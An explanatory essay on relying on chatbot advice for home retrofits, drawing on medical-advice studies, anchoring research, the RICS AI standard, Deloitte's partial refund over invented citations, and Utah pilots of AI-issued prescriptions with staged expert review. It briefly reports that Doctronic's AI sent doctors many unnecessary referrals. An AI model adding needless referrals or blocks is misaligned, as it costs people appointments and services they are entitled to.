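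A weak check may not be worth its price. In the heat pump example, if seeing the chatbot's figure reduced the engineer's chance of noticing a mistake from 80% to 30%, the $300 check would prevent an average loss of only $270. The owner can avoid much of this problem by asking the engineer to calculate the size before showing them the chatbot's answer.

### The first number

People's estimates can also shift towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) recounts an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, although the wheel was unrelated to the question.

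A chatbot's price estimate could work the same way. Suppose it tells an owner that a heat pump costs about $5,000, and three installers then quote $9,000, $9,500 and $6,000. The owner may treat $5,000 as the normal price and choose the $6,000 quote without asking why it is so much lower than the others. If that quote leaves out the electrical work, the owner has compared prices for different work.

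It's less clear how much of this anchoring is a bias. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, questions the label. Unlike a wheel spun before a question about the United Nations, a chatbot's estimate contains some information about the answer, so an owner who knows nothing about heat pump prices should move towards it. The mistake is giving it more weight than a quote from somebody who has seen the house. There seems to be little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how strongly people anchor on chatbots' prices.

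Chatbots are subject to anchoring too. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) analyse how irrelevant numbers in the prompt shift LLMs' estimates. An owner who asks "Is $12,000 fair for this heat pump?" may therefore get a higher estimate than one who asks for a 90% range before mentioning the quote.

### Why people did worse than the models they used

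Even when a model can answer a question correctly, the person using it may not end up with the right answer. The best evidence is an Oxford-led randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache during a night out. Participants had to name possible causes and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

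When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

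The answers went missing at two points.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 90.8% to 99.2%, depending on the model |
| Mentioned during a person's conversation with the model | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| Named in the person's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because people gave the model too little information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person added further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

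The rest of the loss came afterwards, when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%, so people had hardly any success in picking out the correct suggestions. A homeowner choosing from a list of twelve retrofit measures has a similar problem.

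The participants were acting out a scenario, and the data come from August to October 2024. Current models know more medicine, but this study suggests that knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tested 11 models including GPT-5.5, found that they still often recommended non-urgent care when they should have asked for more information. Doctors rely heavily on questioning patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study in which doctors needed only the referral letter and the patient's history to reach the diagnosis they eventually accepted for 66 of 80 new patients.

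The method of testing can also make chatbots look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that exam-style prompts cause some of the errors measured when chatbots judge how urgent a case is. Testing with simulated users, however, can make chatbots look better than they are. When Bean and colleagues had LLMs play the patients, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than real people did. High scores with simulated users are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will help a household.

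### What a household needs to know

Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, ran a similar test on home energy. They gave 85 people access to ChatGPT-4o, loaded with electricity data from a house in Austin, Texas, and asked for five changes in behaviour that would cut the bill. The test shows how people ask for this kind of advice, although it didn't involve retrofits.

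Participants' prompts had a median length of 16.2 words, and ChatGPT's replies were about twelve times as long. More than 94% of participants identified the obvious targets, the air conditioning and the pool pump, but they often missed less obvious ones. On average, their conclusions matched about two-thirds of the reference answers.

Knowing about home energy made no measurable difference. People who rated themselves as more experienced with AI identified about 77% of the target appliances, compared with about 67% for the others. This is weak evidence that experience with AI helps, because it was the only significant difference among 20 comparisons. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one significant result by luck (1 − 0.95²⁰).

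Three conversations that the researchers chose as examples suggest what might help. One participant asked several follow-up questions about savings and electricity rates but never questioned ChatGPT's initial recommendations, which didn't fit its own analysis of the data. The final list matched only 20% of the reference. Another rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator as impractical, explained that the house couldn't get much warmer, proposed ceiling fans, and asked whether running the pool pump less would affect the water. ChatGPT revised its advice, and the final list matched the reference completely. A third participant's list matched 80% with hardly any effort, so luck also plays a part.

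For a retrofit, the owner needs to know their heating fuel, yearly bill, budget, which rooms are damp or cold, and how long they expect to stay. They don't need to know how a heat pump works, but they do need to be willing to tell the chatbot when a suggestion doesn't suit them. It may matter more that they recognise when a question about gas or wiring is beyond what a chatbot can settle.

### Professional rules and a partial refund

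Professionals who use chatbots remain responsible for the advice they sell. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value and inspect property and manage building costs, has written this into a standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025). The standard has applied to members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. It requires a basic understanding of the types of AI system, their risk of bias and the risks to data, according to TWinFM's *RICS Publishes Global Standard on AI Use in Surveying* (2025). Firms must also have clear policies on issues such as data use.

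In *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, RICS describes the surveyor's part as framing the work at the start and taking responsibility for the result. The studies above suggest that both matter, since people lost correct answers by leaving out facts and by choosing badly among suggestions. But the standard doesn't specify how to check a payback period, for example, because it regulates conduct and contains no technical detail, as Ward (2026) explains in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*.

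The standard also covers only RICS members and the firms RICS regulates. A builder who pastes a chatbot's figures into a quote may not belong to any body with such rules. The law firm CMS says in *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026) that the standard matters to the insurers who cover professionals against claims. An owner who gets bad advice from a surveyor may be able to claim on that insurance, but an owner who asked a chatbot directly has no surveyor to claim against.

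Rules work only if people follow them. In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a $290,000 report. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quote from a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported for Fortune. After a researcher outside the firm noticed the errors, Deloitte issued a revised version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model.

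The firm had a review procedure, but Deloitte (2025) admitted in its apology to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The errors were also among the easiest to catch, because anyone who tried to open the sources would have found that some didn't exist. An overestimated saving from wall insulation would have been much harder to spot.

Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). If that is true, the findings never depended on the sources cited for them. A client can test for this by asking which recommendation would change if a particular source or figure were wrong.

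### Relaxing review as evidence builds up

A pilot in Utah offers a way to reduce expert review gradually. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne treatments. The AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, for adults whose acne isn't severe, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A separate pilot by Legion Health covers renewals of some psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce has published its conditions for relaxing review.

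| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Legion: psychiatric renewals |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews each case before the prescription goes out | 100 patients | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| The AI issues prescriptions and doctors review them afterwards | 500 patients, reviewed daily | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| Doctors review a sample | Weekly | Monthly |

Under Legion's thresholds, doctors may disagree with at most four of a system's first 250 decisions. A system with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass this stage about 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% about 13%. The test is therefore good at stopping systems that are often wrong, but much worse at detecting rare but serious errors. If one decision in 1,000 would seriously harm a patient, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 contain no such case (0.999²⁵⁰).

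Doctors' agreement with the AI is also an imperfect measure of safety. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may agree too readily, as the radiologists did, which would raise the agreement rate without making the AI more accurate. Having doctors decide some cases before they see the recommendation would show how large this effect is.

Early results are available from an older Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two doctors agreed in 97% of those, according to Human Progress. That standard is lenient, because if each doctor agreed only 83% of the time, independently of the other, at least one would still agree in 97% of cases (1 − 0.17²). The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription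 refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has started an independent review.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. A critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) objected that the AI can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. The same objection applies to advice about houses, which a chatbot can't measure either. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law and health policy scholar, called Doctronic's accountability for injuries murky, TechTarget reports. Nolla's contract is clearer on liability in one respect, because it bars Nolla's terms of service from excluding liability for harm caused by the AI, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of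 Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

A retrofit service could copy much of this design. Engineers could independently calculate the heat pump size for the first few hundred homes, then only for a random sample if the chatbot's answers were close enough to theirs. The service could offer a fixed menu of measures and refer every house with damp walls or gas appliances to a person, much as Legion's system refers patients to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or pregnancy. The main difference is that feedback may be slower. Acne treatments can show their effects within weeks or months, but rot behind new insulation may take years to appear, long after engineers have stopped checking every home.

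### The case against checking everything

Having an expert check every output also has drawbacks. Utah's Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and argues that automating routine renewals gives clinicians more time for harder cases. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a doctor had to approve every prescription indefinitely, the price and waiting time would probably rise.

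Too much caution also wastes experts' time. In Doctronic's results, the AI passed 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals (about 9 of every 100 requests) unnecessary. This caution is reasonable for a new system, but each unnecessary referral takes an appointment another patient could have used.

Waiting for an expert can cost money in retrofits too. The heat pump in the invented house saves $600 a year. If all of that falls in a six-month heating season, an owner who waits three winter months for an assessor loses about $300. The wait is clearly worth it for a gas connection or a structural change. But the owner could try draught strips around a door without waiting, and would lose perhaps $20 if the room didn't feel warmer.

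The access argument is strongest for people who would otherwise get no advice, but it depends on a chatbot being better than what they would do without one. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots were no better. Newer chatbots that ask better questions may change that result, but they would need to be tested with real people.
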